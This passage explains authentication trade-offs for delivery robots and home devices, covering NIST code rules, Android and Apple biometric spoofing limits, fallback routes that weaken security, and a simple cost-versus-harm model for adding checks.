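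If the second factor is a code sent to a phone, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires at least six digits, which gives a hundred times as many combinations as the delivery robot's four. The code must work only once and expire within ten minutes, and requesting a new one must not reset the count of failed attempts. NIST no longer accepts having the user compare two codes and tap to approve. Attackers had sent so many requests that some people approved one just to stop them. A delivery robot that sent "Open now?" to the recipient's phone would be vulnerable to the same attack, so it is better for the recipient to type a code from one device into the other.

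Android's *Biometrics* ranks PINs, patterns and passwords as the primary tier, with the highest security, and puts all biometrics, including the face, in a secondary tier. Biometrics rank lower because they can accept fakes. A face system in the middle class may accept between 7 and 20 percent of fakes overall and up to 40 percent of a single kind, though Android strongly recommends no more than 20 percent for any one kind.

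According to Android, a phone in the lowest class asks for the PIN, pattern or password after three failed attempts, four idle hours, or 24 hours regardless of use. Three independent attempts still give an attacker a 66 percent chance of at least one success if a fake passes 30 percent of the time, the most that Android allows for this class overall. At the top class's limit of 7 percent, the chance would be 20 percent. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that critics wanted a limit closer to 1 percent. At 1 percent, the attacker's chance would be 3 percent.

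Face ID requires a passcode after five failed matches, which limits how often an attacker can try a mask. This doesn't add a second factor, because either the face or the passcode alone opens the phone. Someone who has watched the owner type the passcode doesn't need a mask, and a housemate can watch more easily than a stranger can.

### Costs, and the way round

Each required check takes time and turns away some rightful users, as the delivery robot's figures show. Yang and colleagues measured less than half a second for the exchange of encryption keys, so the customer probably spends longer finding and reading out the code. Neither TurtleBot3 study compares how long a handover takes with and without the extra checks.

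Some people can't use a particular factor. A patient may be unable to speak clearly or hold a phone, and a nurse may be wearing a mask and gloves. NIST requires services that send codes over the telephone network to offer an alternative, because some users have no coverage. Face recognition also fails in ordinary situations. Apple's HomeView, a screen for controlling the home, probably won't recognise people wearing sunglasses, according to MacRumors' *HomeView Tidbits* (2026).

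The alternative can undo the benefit. Suppose an office door requires a badge and a face, and an attacker passes both 3 percent of the time. The reception desk also issues temporary badges that open the door without a face check, and an impostor can talk the staff into issuing one 20 percent of the time. An attacker who tries both routes then succeeds in

$$1-(1-0.03)(1-0.20)\approx 0.22$$

or 22 percent of cases, if the outcomes are independent. Halving the success rate at the door would lower this by only about one percentage point, whereas halving it at the desk would lower it by almost ten. NIST closes some easy routes by banning email for login codes and security questions such as the name of a first pet.

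A strict limit on failed attempts also lets someone lock the owner out by holding up a bad photograph a few times. This does little harm if the owner can restore access at once with a phone or PIN, but more if the device imposes a long wait.

### Matching the check to the harm

The extra check is worth its cost only if a successful attack would do enough damage. In a simple model, this is the case when

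$$a\,(p_1-p_2)\,H>c$$

where $a$ is the share of uses that are attacks, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the attacker's chances without and with the second factor, $H$ is the harm from one success, and $c$ is the cost of the extra check each time. Suppose one handover in 10,000 is an attack, the second factor lowers the attacker's chance from 30 to 3 percent, and the delay costs ten cents. The check then pays for itself if a wrong handover does more than about 3,700 euros of harm. A cup of coffee from Hyundai's DAL-e Delivery is far below that, but the wrong patient receiving a strong medicine could be far above it. The model's weak point is $a$, since valuable goods attract more attackers and no published figures show how often people try to deceive delivery robots.

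Apple has begun to make such distinctions within a single device, the iPhone Duo, a folding phone with a fingerprint reader. In November 2026, a test version of its software added face unlocking through the phone's ordinary camera. iMore's *iPhone Duo gets face unlock in iOS 27.3 beta* (2026) reports that the face opens the phone, but Apple Pay and passwords still require a fingerprint. On phones with Face ID, the face can also approve payments, according to Apple's *Face ID & Privacy*.

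Accuracy is not the main reason for the difference. *„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID* (Olma, 2026) quotes Apple as telling Gizmodo that the camera is about as accurate as the fingerprint reader, which accepts one stranger in 50,000, but lacks the same protections. Neither that figure nor Face ID's one in a million covers attacks with photographs or masks.

On 8 October 2026, five days before Apple announced HomeView, Jadhav (2026) reported in *Apple plans face and voice recognition for smart home hub* that the device would use the face and voice for personalisation and keep the iPhone for stronger authentication. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple unveils Apple HomeView, a new way to enjoy entertainment* (2026), HomeView recognises up to six people and shows each of them their own content, including messages, calendars and the locations of people and devices in Find My.

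Blake (2026) reports in *Apple HomeView Anti-Spoofing Lockout Explained* that the hub prompts the user to unlock their iPhone after three attempts with a fake face. Apple is also developing waits of up to eight hours. The limit counts only fakes that the hub detects, so it does not stop one that passes on the first try.

Personalisation can let an impostor read someone's messages or see where they are, which can do real damage, for example in an abusive relationship. The likely impostor at home is someone the user knows. A sibling may look like the user, has plenty of photographs of them, and may know their iPhone passcode, so the face and the phone are less independent factors against a relative than against a burglar. A more cautious design would show the calendar after recognising the face, but require the phone before opening messages or locations.

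Some commands should work without any check. If a drone flies towards a child, it should obey a stop signal from whoever is nearest, because a false stop usually does little harm and a refused one could cause an injury. The same drone could reasonably require a face and a PIN before taking off.
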